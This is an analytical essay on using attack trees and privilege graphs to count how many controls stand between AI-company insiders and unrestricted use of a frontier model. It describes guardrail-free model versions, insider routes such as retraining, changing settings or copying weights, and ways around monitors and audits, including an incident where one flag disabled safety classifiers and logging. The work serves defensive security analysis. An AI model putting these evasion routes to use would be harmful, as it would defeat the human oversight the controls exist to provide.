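# Attack Trees and Privilege Graphs for Counting the Controls Between AI Company Insiders and Unrestricted Model Use

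## What the analysis measures and why it is applied to AI companies

Security engineers use attack trees, privilege graphs and cut calculations to find the ways past a set of safeguards and count the obstacles on each. At a company that builds frontier AI models, the most capable models of their day, these methods can help determine how many controls must fail before a person in a given role can use a frontier model without restrictions. The number might be four for a junior researcher but only one for the head of infrastructure, and nobody would know that until someone had drawn the diagram.

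A role is a job together with its permissions and authority, so two people with the same title but different system permissions hold different roles. A control is any measure a person must satisfy, switch off or evade before a step can succeed, such as a manager's approval, a code review or a monitor that raises an alert. Unrestricted model use means using a frontier model with no effective refusals, monitoring or usage limits, so someone who talks a model out of its refusals while a monitor records the conversation does not have unrestricted use. A route is a sequence or combination of steps that gives someone in a particular role unrestricted model use.

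Suppose an engineer at a company could get unrestricted use of a model by either of two routes. One has two controls, because the engineer must get a colleague's sign-off and then defeat a monitor. The other only involves changing a configuration that one reviewer checks, so it has one control. The number for the engineer's role is therefore one, because a person who wants to get through will look for the easiest way. Adding a third control to the longer route would cost money without changing that number.

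### Why companies have models without guardrails

Commercial AI models refuse some requests because their developers train them to, and separate programs called classifiers block certain exchanges. A guardrail-free model, which developers usually call "helpful-only", is a version that complies with all requests.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) explains that the company, which develops the Claude models, makes a reduced-refusal version whenever it tests a production model. Such a version does not comply with quite every request. When Anthropic audited the reduced-refusal version of Claude Opus 4.6, it found almost no overt refusals, even where the standing instructions told the model to refuse. The few exceptions were hard to reproduce and concerned suicide methods and the handling of model weights, the numerical parameters that make up a trained model.

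Developers build helpful-only models mainly for testing. If a model refuses to discuss dangerous biology, its developer learns little about how much of it the model knows. Anthropic wants to measure the worst that could happen if a thief stole the model or a user found a highly effective way around its refusals. It also uses helpful-only versions to produce training data for its classifiers and to play knowledgeable, ill-intentioned users in automated audits. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a later case, in which the company ran a helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 through a simulated influence campaign. This would have been hard to do with a model that kept refusing to take part. The model scored in the range that Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation, but Anthropic called the result inconclusive because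 the test appeared to be saturated and the targets were simulated people.

Outside evaluators want these versions too. A comment on the LessWrong post *Model access for third parties* quotes the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, under which companies give evaluation teams, as appropriate, the version with the fewest safety mitigations, "such as a helpful-only model version, if it exists". The commenter adds that METR, an independent evaluator, has said publicly that OpenAI gave it "railfree" access to GPT-5.6 Sol before release. A company can therefore have legitimate reasons to keep a guardrail-free model on its systems and to let several groups of people use it.

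An evaluator with permission to use a guardrail-free model is still restricted if somebody reads a log of every prompt. The analyst asks what it would take to remove the logging, the review and the limits on use as well.

Even a company with no guardrail-free version has a related problem, because its staff get the newest models before anyone else. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) expected the most advanced systems to exist first inside the companies that build them, and some to be used only there. They noted that the internal version of a model may have different safeguards and permissions from the public one. They found no public evidence that companies do or do not run internal models with less scrutiny. They recommended tiered access, with written rules on who may use an internal model and under what conditions, and tiers based on need and possibly security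 clearance.

### How an insider differs from an outside attacker

An insider is a person whose job gives them access, authority or knowledge that an outsider lacks. These are the three attributes of insiders in *Preventive and Protective Measures against Insider Threats* (2020), the International Atomic Energy Agency's guide for nuclear facilities, and any one of them is enough to make somebody dangerous.

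An insider's obvious advantage is access, since an ordinary login puts them past several controls that an outsider would first have to break through. A company therefore cannot have one number for its overall security, because the same arrangement of controls gives a different count for each starting point.

Authority is easier to overlook. The IAEA gives the example of a headquarters manager who has little physical access to a nuclear site but could issue a counterfeit delivery order that sends material elsewhere. The equivalent at an AI company would be an executive who has no server permissions but can tell someone who does to make an exception. That executive would look harmless in a list of system permissions. An approval is also a weaker control when the approver reports to the requester.

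Insiders' knowledge affects when they act as much as how. They can pick the weakest target and the best moment, and the IAEA warns that they may spread an act over a long period, in steps too small for any single check to catch. A monitor that works well but goes down for maintenance one weekend a month does little to stop an insider who knows the schedule.

Under the IAEA's definition, an insider may hold any position, from the lowest to the highest. The definition also includes people the operator does not employ but who have periodic authorised access, such as vendors, contractors and inspectors. Applied to an AI company, it includes outside evaluators and contract workers who rate a model's answers.

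The analysis counts the controls that would stand in the way if the person in a given role tried to gain unrestricted use of a model. It does not consider motive. The IAEA lists money, ideology, revenge, ego and coercion as motives, and a company has good reason to worry about all of them when it hires. Background checks reduce the number of people who are likely to try, but they do not stop someone who has passed them and later changes their mind or comes under pressure from someone else. Calling a role dangerous because few controls stand in the way does not accuse the person who holds it.

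### Why the analysis includes the most senior people

In most organisations, the security team works for senior leaders, who approve the security policy, appoint the person who runs it and can usually waive it. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (April 2025), published by the research organisation Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued that this arrangement is a mistake at frontier AI companies, where security must hold against even the most senior insiders.

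Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar are concerned that one person or a very small group could use advanced AI to seize power, even in an established democracy. Until now, anyone attempting a coup has needed the cooperation of many others, such as soldiers and officials, who could refuse. If AI systems can do their work, a coup depends less on their cooperation. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe leaders who replace staff with AI systems loyal only to them, developers who build hidden loyalties into systems that others will rely on, and officials who keep the strongest capabilities for their own use. A model that declines to help with an illegal seizure of power is an obstacle to such plans. A version without guardrails removes that obstacle, and the leaders of the company that made the model are best placed to obtain one.

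The point about security does not depend on a coup being likely, because any serious misuse by a chief executive would exploit the same gap in controls. A company that counts controls only for its junior staff leaves out the roles with the most authority.

The measures they propose are mostly familiar from banking and other fields that handle valuable things:

- Logged access, so that every use of a guardrail-free model leaves a record for other people to examine.
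- Multi-party permission, so that nobody can open such a model alone.
- Separation of duties, so that the person who approves a step is a different person from the one who carries it out.
- Not training guardrail-free models at all.

The last of these measures removes the helpful-only model that the others guard. It also conflicts with the testing described above. The words "if it exists" in the EU code suggest that its drafters foresaw companies without a helpful-only version. As a compromise, a company can train one for a particular test and delete it afterwards. This shortens the time during which anyone can misuse the model but doesn't remove the ability to make another.

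Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that safeguards can constrain even a leader with the power to order them removed. Removing existing safeguards is harder than never building them, because other people can notice the removal and resist it. The leader needs someone to make the change, and colleagues who have worked under a two-person rule for a year will ask why it has gone, so a leader with a bad reason has to come up with a convincing justification.

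I think this reply is right but limited, and it is stronger at a company where many people run the systems than at one where a few do. It becomes weaker as AI takes over technical work, since a leader who can have an AI system make the change does not need to persuade an engineer. Anyone counting controls should treat an order to remove a safeguard as a step like any other, and ask who must agree to it and who finds out. If nobody has to agree and nobody finds out, the safeguard should not be included in the chief executive's count, even if it looks solid to people lower in the company.

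### Four general kinds of route

The routes to unrestricted model use fall roughly into four kinds, and they call for different controls.

An insider might use a version of the model that already exists without guardrails. The insider would then have no refusals to bypass, so the only remaining controls would be those that govern access to that version and record its use.

An insider might instead retrain an ordinary model until it stops refusing. Anthropic describes its own reduced-refusal versions as lightly fine-tuned variants of production models, which suggests that they needed little further training. That training may be easy for someone who already has the weights, computing power and relevant skill, so the main obstacles are the controls on the weights and training jobs. A policy of never keeping a guardrail-free model is valuable, but it does not prevent an insider from making one.

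An insider could also change settings, because much of what restricts a model lies outside the model. Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic offers to the general public, and Claude Mythos 5.1, which it offers directly only to vetted users, have identical weights but differ in the safeguards Anthropic places around them. Someone authorized to alter such safeguards can loosen a model's restrictions without changing the model itself.

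The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an accident that shows how much can depend on one setting. From May 2025 until April 2026, Anthropic's classifiers against biological weapons did not run on traffic through its human-feedback platforms, to which roughly 50,000 people had access. A flag meant only for internal use had switched off both blocking and logging. An analyst who counted these as two controls would have overcounted by one.

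Finally, an insider might copy the weights and run them somewhere else, outside the company's monitors and usage limits. The copy would still have the refusals that the developer trained into the model, so the insider would probably have to retrain it as well. Running a very large model also takes a great deal of hardware. Routes that combine kinds like this are common enough that the four kinds are best used as a checklist for finding routes, because an analyst who files each route under only one kind will miss some.

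### The three tools and the use of a count

An attack tree starts from the goal, here unrestricted model use, and breaks it into alternatives, any one of which is enough, and joint requirements, all of which the insider has to meet. It is useful for finding routes to the goal, and an analyst can use a finished tree to list the combinations of steps that would succeed.

A privilege graph is a network in which each point is a set of privileges and each arrow shows how a person who holds one set could gain another. Unlike a table of current permissions, it shows which privileges someone in a given role could gain over several steps.

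A cut calculation finds the smallest set of connections, drawn as arrows in a privilege graph, that a defender would have to close to block every route from a starting role to the goal. The size of that set is a different quantity from the number of controls on the easiest route.

Before granting someone a new permission, a company could work out how it would change the number of controls between that role and unrestricted model use, and reconsider if the count would fall from three to one. A security team with the budget for one more approval step should put it on the easiest route for the most exposed role, but without a diagram it may well put it somewhere more visible. A board might go further and require at least two controls for every role, including the chief executive's. The company could also use the count to check the tiered access that Stix and colleagues recommend, because two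 tiers with the same count are equivalent on this measure even if their names differ.

The larger decision is whether to keep a guardrail-free model between tests. A company could run the analysis with and without the model and compare how many controls each role faces. If deleting the model raises that number from one to three for half the research staff, the company has a strong reason to delete it. If the number doesn't change because the same people can retrain a model with a single approval, the company should work on that approval step first.

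## Attack trees: listing the ways an insider could reach the goal

A company needs a list of the routes an insider could take before it can compare its exposure with and without a guardrail-free model. To make that list with an attack tree, an analyst writes down the insider's goal, lists the ways to achieve it underneath, and breaks each of those down in the same way until only single steps remain.

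Attack trees come from safety engineering, where a fault tree starts from an accident and works down through the combinations of failures that could cause it. *Insider Threat Identification by Process Analysis* (Bishop, Conboy and colleagues, 2014) dates fault trees to the 1960s and mentions NASA's use of them to assess how space missions could fail. According to the survey *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling* (2013), Weiss drew the first graphical models of attacks, called threat logic trees, in 1991, and more than thirty approaches had followed by the time of the survey.

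The term "attack tree" comes from the security technologist Bruce Schneier, whose *Attack Trees* (1999) used the example of opening a safe. A burglar can pick the lock, learn the combination, cut the safe open or arrange for somebody to install it badly. These are alternatives, so they go under an OR node. One way to learn the combination is to eavesdrop. For that to work, the burglar has to listen in and the owner has to say the combination aloud. Both are required, so they go under an AND node.

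Schneier explained the method by example, without defining exactly what a tree means. *Foundations of Attack Trees* (Mauw and Oostdijk, 2005) defines a tree's meaning as a collection of attacks, each of which is a collection of bottom-level steps, and later work builds on this definition. The intermediate nodes help people think but have no meaning of their own. The paper's example tree of ways to get a free lunch reduces to six attacks, including ordering a meal and leaving through the bathroom window. Two trees with different shapes are equivalent if they reduce to the same attacks.

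### Building a tree

The analyst first chooses the root of the tree. Shostack (2014), in *Attack Trees*, a chapter of a threat-modelling textbook, advises using an attacker's goal or a high-impact action. "Unrestricted model use" is a suitable root here. "Use the guardrail-free model" would be too narrow because it leaves out an insider who retrains an ordinary model, and "misuse a model" would be too broad because it includes every user who tricks a public chatbot.

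Shostack suggests several ways to divide the tree's first level of branches, such as by people, process and technology, or by the stages of a product's life. For an AI company, the four kinds of route described earlier can serve as the first level. Within each kind, the analyst has to separate steps that are alternatives from steps that are all required.

Suppose an invented company keeps a guardrail-free model behind a service that logs every prompt. An insider has to reach that model and also has to escape the logging. Leaving out usage limits and the other kinds of route, the tree might look like this:

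- Unrestricted model use, which needs both of:
  - Reach a model that does not refuse, by either:
    - *a*: get a configuration change past its reviewer
    - *b*: get the model owner's approval
  - Use it without monitoring, by either:
    - *a*: get a configuration change past its reviewer
    - *c*: get an exemption from the monitoring team

Step *a* appears twice because one configuration change at this company can both select the model and turn off the logging. Similarly, the flag on Anthropic's contractor platforms switched off both blocking and logging.

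The words "both" and "either" show whether an attacker needs two steps or only one of them. Shostack prints an outline of an attack on voting equipment that lists "gather knowledge" and "gain insider access" side by side, and a reader can't tell whether the attacker needs one or both. Adding "and" and "or" at the ends of lines helps only a little, because it is unclear which lines each word joins. The number of controls an attacker must get past is the sum of the controls on the two steps if both are needed, and the smaller of the two numbers if either is enough.

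Knowing when to stop splitting steps is harder. In *An ontological lens on attack trees*, Oliveira, Nicoletti and colleagues (2025) criticize the method for leaving this entirely to the analyst. A workable rule for counting controls is to stop when each bottom-level step, or leaf, consists of getting past exactly one control. If the analyst split *b* into "write the request" and "obtain the signature", the number of steps would rise from one to two, but the insider's task would be no harder. The opposite mistake is to use a single leaf, "get approval", when the company requires two signatures. Steps that no control guards, such as typing a prompt, can stay in the tree with a value of zero.

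Once the tree is drafted, Schneier recommends handing it to another person, adding whatever they think of, and repeating this, possibly over several months. Shostack tests a tree by asking of each node whether it could happen in another way. Where a safeguard already prevents a step, Shostack marks the node and keeps it, so that later readers know somebody considered it. Keeping blocked steps is especially useful when modeling insiders, since a step that is impossible for a junior researcher may be part of an administrator's ordinary work.

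Drawing an attack tree can change which attacks people worry about. Schneier drew one for reading messages encrypted with PGP, an email security program whose users argued about how long their encryption keys should be. The tree included many easier ways to read the messages than breaking the encryption, such as recording what the user typed, so longer keys would have made little difference. An AI company could make the same mistake by adding protection around its model weights while a single reviewer can approve a change that gives an insider unrestricted use of the model without copying the weights.

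### Minimal attack sets

A minimal attack set is a set of steps that achieves the goal but fails if any one of them is removed. *Efficient and Generic Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis* (Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, Budde and Stoelinga, 2022) gives the example of a thief who wants a PIN code. The thief can either steal the notebook that contains it or intercept transactions and break their weak encryption. Doing all three also works, but that set isn't minimal because stealing the notebook is enough. The tree therefore has two minimal attack sets, one with a single step and one with two.

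Boolean algebra gives these sets mechanically. The analyst writes OR as addition and AND as multiplication, then multiplies out. The invented company's tree is (*a* OR *b*) AND (*a* OR *c*), which becomes:

(*a* + *b*)(*a* + *c*) = *aa* + *ac* + *ab* + *bc*

Two rules shorten the right-hand side. Taking the same step twice adds nothing, so *aa* becomes *a*. Any set that contains a smaller successful set is redundant, and since *a* succeeds alone, *ac* and *ab* drop out. The result is *a* + *bc*, which means the insider can either get one configuration change past its reviewer or obtain both the model owner's approval and the monitoring exemption.

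The shortened list describes every successful attack only if adding steps to a successful attack never makes it fail. This always holds in a tree built from AND and OR nodes, as Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues note, but not always in an office. An insider who asks for an approval they don't need may make the approver curious, and then the larger set of steps fails where the smaller one would have succeeded. Some fault trees have a NOT gate that can express this, but it makes the calculation more complicated. The simplification matters little for counting controls, since a sensible insider doesn't take unnecessary steps.

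### Counting from the bottom up

Multiplying out a large tree takes a long time, so analysts often calculate from the leaves upward. To find the fewest controls between the insider and the goal, they give each leaf the value one. An OR node takes the minimum of the values below it, because the insider can choose the easiest alternative. An AND node takes their sum, because the insider needs them all. The value at the root is the fewest controls for the whole tree.

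Schneier applied the same rules to money. In his example, the cheapest way into the safe without special equipment was to bribe someone who knew the combination, for $20,000. If the owner paid this person more, so that the bribe rose to $80,000, the cost of opening the safe rose only to $60,000, because threatening the person was now cheaper. Similarly, a company that adds three controls to its easiest route may raise the count at the root by only one.

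These shortcuts don't work for every quantity. Mauw and Oostdijk showed that the AND rule has to distribute over the OR rule, as multiplication distributes over addition. Adding at AND and taking the minimum at OR meets this condition, because adding three to the smaller of two numbers gives the same result as adding three to both and taking the smaller. The cost of defending against every attack does not meet it. If one review comes before either of two alternative steps, strengthening that review blocks both attacks, but adding up the cheapest defence against each attack counts the cost of the review twice. A company therefore cannot use this method to find the cheapest way to block all its routes.

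### Why shared steps break the count

The rules for calculating the fewest controls give the wrong answer on the invented company's tree. Each OR node has two leaves with value one, so it also has value one, and the AND node adds the two OR values to get two. The correct answer is one, because *a* satisfies both branches.

The 2021 paper *Efficient Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis* attributes the error to calculating each node's value only from what lies below it. When two branches use the same step, the calculation doesn't detect the overlap, so the sum includes that step twice.

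A bottom-up sum can overstate the number of controls but never understate it, because it may count a step more than once but never omits a necessary one. If one configuration change satisfied ten joint requirements, the sum could be ten when the true count was one, and a company that trusted it would think it was safer than it was.

*A Unified Compositional View of Attack Tree Metrics* (Peterseim and Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, 2025) works through a tree of the same shape with a price on each attack step. An intruder must pass a turnstile and then a door. Distracting the guard costs $30 and gets the intruder past the turnstile, following an employee through the door costs $80, and forging a badge costs $100 and gets the intruder past either barrier. The bottom-up method returns $110, the cost of distracting the guard and following an employee. The cheapest attack costs only $100, because the intruder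 can forge one badge and use it twice.

They treat the two figures as answers to different questions, though. If the intruder needs a separate badge for each barrier, $110 is correct. Mauw and Oostdijk had the same reading in mind: in their trees a shared node means that the attacker performs the step more than once, and they allowed an attack to contain several copies of a step for that reason. So the analyst has to find out how the control works. If one reviewer's approval covers a change that selects the model and switches off the logging, *a* is one step. If the company's system forces those into two changes with separate reviews, they are two leaves and need different names. (Whether two reviews by the same person deserve to count as two is a further matter.)

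Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues prove that the bottom-up method still works when branches share a step, if combining a value with itself leaves it unchanged. The skill an attacker needs meets this condition, since an attack that uses the same difficult step twice requires no more skill than one that uses it once. Whether an attack is possible also meets it. A count of controls doesn't, because adding a shared control's count to itself counts that control twice.

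### How algorithms handle shared steps

Exact counting on trees with shared steps is hard in general. The 2021 paper proves that finding the smallest minimal attack set in such trees is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on all of them. The proof starts from the hard problem of deciding whether a logical formula made of OR clauses joined by AND can be true.

The connection can be sketched by turning the logic formula into an attack tree. For each variable, the attacker has two possible steps, "set it true" and "set it false", and must take at least one. The attacker must also satisfy every clause. With twenty variables, the attacker needs at least twenty steps, and twenty are enough only if some choice of one value per variable satisfies all the clauses. A fast method for finding the smallest attack would therefore also solve the logic problem. The smallest attack is hard to find because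 the same step can help satisfy many clauses.

Current algorithms avoid this problem in many practical cases. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues convert the tree into a binary decision diagram, in which each point is a yes-or-no choice about one step. For the invented company, the first choice is whether the insider takes *a*. An insider who does reaches the goal with a count of one. An insider who doesn't must take *b* and then *c*, for a count of two, and fails if either step is missing. The answer is the lowest count among the paths that end in success. Each choice appears at most once on a path, so no step is counted twice.

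The calculation takes time proportional to the size of the diagram, which grows exponentially with the number of steps in the worst case but is usually compact in practice. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues save more time by looking for modules, parts of the tree that connect to the rest only at their own top node. An analyst can solve each module separately and replace it with a single value. For example, the routes for copying weights can be solved separately from the routes for changing settings if the two share no steps. The same paper extends the method to find the several best attacks, which can show a company what an insider would try after the easiest route was closed.

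Peterseim and Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg keep more information as they work up the tree. For the turnstile and the door, they record four costs: $0 to pass neither, $30 for the turnstile, $80 for the door and $100 for both. The AND node then uses the $100 figure instead of adding $30 and $80. Each additional branch tracked together doubles the number of figures, so this method also takes a lot of computation when many branches share steps.

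A person can do the same thing by hand for a tree that fits on a page. They count once assuming the insider takes the shared step and once assuming the insider doesn't, then keep the smaller count.

### Fitting the tree to a role

So far the tree has been the same for all insiders. Schneier observed that an attacker's characteristics, including access, determine which parts of a tree matter. To tailor a tree to a role, the analyst assigns a value of zero to each step that someone in that role may already perform and marks each step they have no way to attempt as impossible, which simplifies the algebra.

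| Role at the invented company | Marking | Minimal attack sets that remain | Fewest controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | None | {*a*}, {*b*, *c*} | 1 |
| Contractor who cannot submit configuration changes | *a* impossible | {*b*, *c*} | 2 |
| Model owner who can approve their own access | *b* free | {*a*}, {*c*} | 1 |
| Reviewer who can pass their own changes | *a* free | No further step needed | 0 |

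The engineer and the model owner both have a count of one. If the company required a second reviewer for configuration changes, the engineer's count would rise to two, but the model owner's would stay at one because the monitoring exemption would still be enough. A company that looked only at the original counts would expect the new control to protect against both.

The markings also depend on details that job descriptions rarely contain. For example, a reviewer who can approve other people's changes but not their own still has to get their changes past another reviewer, so *a* is not free for them. "Impossible" describes only what the contractor can do today. A contractor who could obtain an engineer's permissions would soon have the same count as an engineer.

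In *Using Attack Trees to Identify Malicious Attacks from Authorized Insiders* (2005), Indrajit Ray and Nayot Poolsapassit turned this kind of tailoring into a monitoring system. They started from earlier work in which users declared what they planned to do on a computer system before logging in, and a monitor raised an alert when someone strayed too far from their plan. The weakness of that approach was that a person could stay within the plan and still attack the system.

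Their method compares each declared plan with an attack tree for the whole system. One algorithm removes every connection that needs operations outside the plan. Another removes any subgoal that the user can no longer reach from the bottom of the tree. They call what is left a "minimal cut", which is misleading because it is neither a minimal attack set nor a minimum cut in a network. If nothing is left, the tree contains no attack that this user could complete with the declared operations.

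When something is left, the system tracks the user's progress through it. Each move up the tree counts as one unit of effort, and the system divides the effort used so far by the least effort needed to reach the root. In Ray and Poolsapassit's example, a user has completed three units out of ten. They call the resulting three-tenths the probability of an attack, but it measures progress. An honest administrator whose job includes those first three units would get the same score as a thief who had completed them.

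Unlike ordinary alerts, the method could detect a series of permitted actions that together lead to a known form of attack. It cannot detect attacks missing from the tree. The paper also excludes attacks that use information or resources outside the computer system, so the tree would not show an executive persuading an engineer to make an exception. Separate trees for each user hide collusion, so Ray and Poolsapassit recommend keeping the tree for the whole system where collusion is a concern. However, that tree can combine the actions of two people who have never spoken to each other and report a subgoal as complete. The score never falls, even after an administrator has dealt with the problem. Ray and Poolsapassit had not yet built a prototype when they published, so the paper contains no evidence of how often the warnings would be right.

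### Deriving the tree from a description of the work

An attack tree drawn from memory includes only the attacks its author remembers. Bishop and colleagues instead generated theirs from a detailed model of how an organisation does its work. To model vote counting in Yolo County, California, they interviewed election officials, observed elections and read training materials, then corrected the model with the officials until it was detailed enough. The model records each task, the documents that go in and out of it, and the type of person or machine that performs it.

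They then specified a failure, in which wrong final totals reach the step that reports them to the state, and their software built a fault tree for it. The tree had twelve minimal cut sets, the fault-tree term for minimal attack sets. They print three of the twelve. One contains a single event, a recount that produces a wrong result. Another contains two events, a rescan of the ballots that gives wrong totals and a random audit that reports no problem. The last contains three events: a faulty first scan, a comparison of totals that misses the error, and an audit that also misses it.

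An AI company could apply the same method to its process for granting access to a guardrail-free model. The failure would be an access grant reaching the person who carries it out without genuine approval. Because the tree would come from a description of the process, it would include steps that a brainstorming session might skip, such as renewals and emergency exceptions.

In the election results, the recount appears as a single point of failure partly because Bishop and colleagues did not break it down further. A recount has internal checks, so a more detailed model might have replaced that one event with several. A count of one can therefore mean either that a process is weak or that it was not modelled in enough detail.

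The two-event set has a subtler problem. It requires that the random audit lead to no objection, but the fault tree does not distinguish between an audit that the insider corrupted and one that missed the false totals by chance. Because the audit recounts only 1% of the ballots, the insider may be able to leave it alone and accept some risk of being caught. The same problem would arise at an AI company that reviewed one prompt in a hundred. The review would add one to the count, even though an insider who sent only a few prompts would usually get past it by luck.

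One person might also be responsible for two events. In the model, the same type of official could perform both the rescan and the audit, although the actual rules for assigning staff might prevent one person from doing both. Bishop and colleagues present this as a promising approach whose effectiveness "remains to be seen".

### What a node stands for

All these calculations assume that everyone agrees on what the labels mean. Oliveira and colleagues used a formal vocabulary of risk to examine attack trees and found that authors use nodes for goals, actions, events, situations and physical objects, sometimes in the same diagram. In one published tree for an industrial control system, "Database" is a leaf under "Incorrect estimates to customers". A program can include that leaf in a minimal attack set, but nobody could tell from the label what the attacker is supposed to do to the database.

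The same looseness would make a count of controls unreliable. A leaf called "monitor" at an AI company could mean that the insider disables the monitor, that the monitor is down for maintenance, or that nobody reads its alert. Disabling the monitor requires the insider to act, while maintenance only requires waiting. The label "get an exemption from the monitoring team" avoids this ambiguity because it names both an action and the people who could refuse. Shostack similarly recommends active labels like "modify file".

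AND nodes are ambiguous too, because the diagram looks the same whether the two steps under a node are parts of a larger action or separate causes of an event. Oliveira and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that two people drawing trees for the same scenario would produce completely different ones. They propose storing the attackers, assets, weaknesses and events in a structured database with fixed definitions, and generating attack trees from that.

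A large company might find this worthwhile. A smaller team can get some of the benefit by having two analysts draw the tree separately and then compare their minimal attack sets. Comparing the sets is better than comparing the drawings because, as Mauw and Oostdijk show, trees that look quite different can contain the same attacks. If one analyst has a two-step set that the other lacks, they have something specific to discuss. Agreement is weaker evidence, since both may have missed the same branch.

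### Whether the trees become too large

Franqueira and van Eck argue in *Defense against Insider Threat* that detailed methods such as attack trees may become unusable for analyzing insider threats because there are too many possibilities to consider. One cause they give is the wide range of goals an insider might have, such as fraud, stealing information or sabotage.

Their alternative sorts insider strategies into four deliberately broad trees, for preparation, gaining access, abusing access and abusing permissions, and combines them in a simple pattern to give six scenarios. Applied to business transactions at a fictitious bank, the method found nine risks, five of them high priority, in a process that had seemed well protected. It is quick and doesn't depend on guessing what an insider wants. But it rates each defence only as high or low, based on the participants' judgement, and doesn't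 count the controls on a route.

The objection is weaker when the goal is fixed. An analysis of unrestricted model use has one root, so the cause that Franqueira and van Eck name does not apply. Ray and Poolsapassit build a tree for one user that contains only the branches that user's work makes possible, and it may be much smaller than the full tree. Schneier's trees are also reusable, so an analyst who needs the value of "get a configuration change past review" can take it from a finished subtree without reading the details. Shostack would put each subtree on its own page and use a summary tree to show how they connect.

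Bishop and colleagues say that large fault trees have caused them no difficulty because software does the analysis. But software helps more with calculating large trees than with understanding them. A tree with five joint requirements and four alternatives for each has only twenty leaves, but if no steps are shared, it has 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 1,024 minimal attack sets. A computer can list them quickly, but a security team is unlikely to read them all. Bishop and colleagues also note that adding too much detail to their process models could produce too many sets to be helpful.

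For a single goal, the sensible compromise is to have software keep the whole tree and people examine the smallest sets of controls for each role. A set of six controls rarely needs discussion while another set has only one. Keeping the tree up to date is harder, because every new tool, exception or change of permissions can add a leaf or leave an existing one with no control to stop the insider, so an old count may no longer be accurate.

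## Privilege graphs: tracing what each role can turn into

An attack tree treats each role's permissions as fixed. The contractor's count in the invented company's tree was two, and it would stay at two even if the contractor found a way to act as an engineer, because the tree cannot represent one role turning into another.

*Privilege Graph* (Dacier and Deswarte, 1994) proposed a graph in which each point is a set of privileges. An arrow from X to Y means that every user who can acquire the privileges in X can also acquire those in Y. If X leads to Y and Y leads to Z, anyone who starts with X can end up with Z. To find out whether a role could reach a goal, the analyst only has to check whether a path of arrows leads from the role to the goal.

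A point often corresponds to one person's account or to a group, but it can be narrower, such as all of one user's read rights on files of a certain kind. Dacier and Deswarte define such a point by its description instead of listing the files, so it also covers any files of that kind that the user gains later.

### How harmless permissions add up

Suppose that contractors at the invented company maintain a set-up script that engineers run from their own accounts every morning. Whoever edits the script controls what an engineer's account does when it runs, so the graph has an arrow from contractor to engineer with no control on it. Engineers may also submit configuration changes for one reviewer to check, so a second arrow runs from engineer to unrestricted model use, with the reviewer as its one control. The contractor's count is therefore one, even though a manager who looked at any of these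 permissions alone would probably approve it.

The manual for Kuang, an old permission checker, survives in the source code of the DragonFly BSD operating system and gives a similar example. Tom belongs to an ordinary staff group whose members can write to one of Dick's start-up files. Dick belongs to a much more privileged group whose members can replace the password database. Tom can therefore become the super-user, the Unix account with power over everything. According to the manual, such mistakes kept recurring because users did not understand how the parts of the permission system interact. Baldwin's *Rule Based Analysis of Computer Security* (1987) likewise traces serious security holes to users who configured their protections laxly or inconsistently.

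Many arrows come from sensible arrangements, though. Dacier and Deswarte describe a Unix feature that lets John, before going on holiday, allow Fred to log in as John without learning John's password. This is safer than sharing the password. But if Fred has made the same arrangement with a third person, that person can also act as John, and John may not know that person. An AI company creates the same kind of arrow whenever an approver names a deputy. Removing every arrow would stop people from doing their jobs, so the company needs to know which ones lead to the goal.

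### Building and searching the graph

The analyst starts by collecting the accounts, the groups and their members, the permissions on files and services, and the rules for delegating authority, then turns each into one or more arrows. An arrow goes from each member to the group, from anyone with write access to a program to the person who runs it, and from a deputy to the approver. The analyst then marks the goal and chooses a starting point for each role.

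To find what a role can reach, a program lists every point one arrow away from it, then every new point one arrow away from those, and stops when a round adds nothing. If the list includes the goal, the role has a route to it. The program examines each arrow at most once, so the search is fast even on a large graph.

Grouping privileges into sets keeps the graph small. Dacier and Deswarte compared their method with one that tracks every right on every file separately. In an example where each user could pass on rights over *m* files, the other method took about *m*/2 times as many steps, or about 500 times as many for 1,000 files. The saving shrinks if the sets overlap a lot. Their method also becomes cumbersome if people can pass on the permissions that the rules check before allowing a transfer, as an administrator of the access system often can.

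Dacier, Deswarte and Kaâniche's *Models and tools for quantitative assessment of operational security* describes a tool that built the graph automatically for Unix systems. Ortalo's *Implementation of a Distributed Security Monitoring Tool* presents a later version, ESOPE, which checked every machine in a network, typically once a day, and compared each run with the one before. Ortalo automated the comparison because raw audit reports were too long for administrators to find what mattered in them.

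Security teams now use tools that work on the same principle. One of the best known, BloodHound, draws the accounts, groups and computers in Microsoft's identity systems as points and the permissions between them as arrows, then searches for paths to powerful accounts. *2025 State of Attack Path Management* (2025), by SpecterOps, the company behind BloodHound, argues that the problem has grown because each new technology brings its own identities and its own way of handling privilege, while organisations have had little ability to see how they connect. SpecterOps sells products for this problem, so it has some reason to overstate the urgency, but the technical point matches what the LAAS team found on Unix in the 1990s.

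An AI company's privilege graph needs to cover more than office accounts, because many of the routes to unrestricted model use would end at the model registry, the system that schedules training jobs or the tool that records approvals. The graph also needs a point for each AI agent that has its own account. If an agent has broader permissions than the employee who instructs it, the graph needs an arrow from the employee to the agent.

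### Turning arrows into effort

A path shows that a role could reach the goal, but not how much effort it would take. Anyone can guess a password with enough luck, so a graph that included every conceivable step would connect almost everything to everything. Dacier and colleagues therefore gave each arrow a success rate, λ. The chance that an attacker succeeds before spending effort *e* is 1 − exp(−λ*e*), and the mean effort is 1/λ. On a single path the mean efforts add, so two steps with rates of 1 and 0.5 take 1 + 2 = 3 units of effort on average.

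When there are several paths, the answer depends on how the attacker chooses between them. Dacier and colleagues compare the attacker to someone in a maze whose transparent doors open one way and have locks of different quality. The person can see into the neighbouring rooms but does not know the maze's overall layout, and can work on several locks at once.

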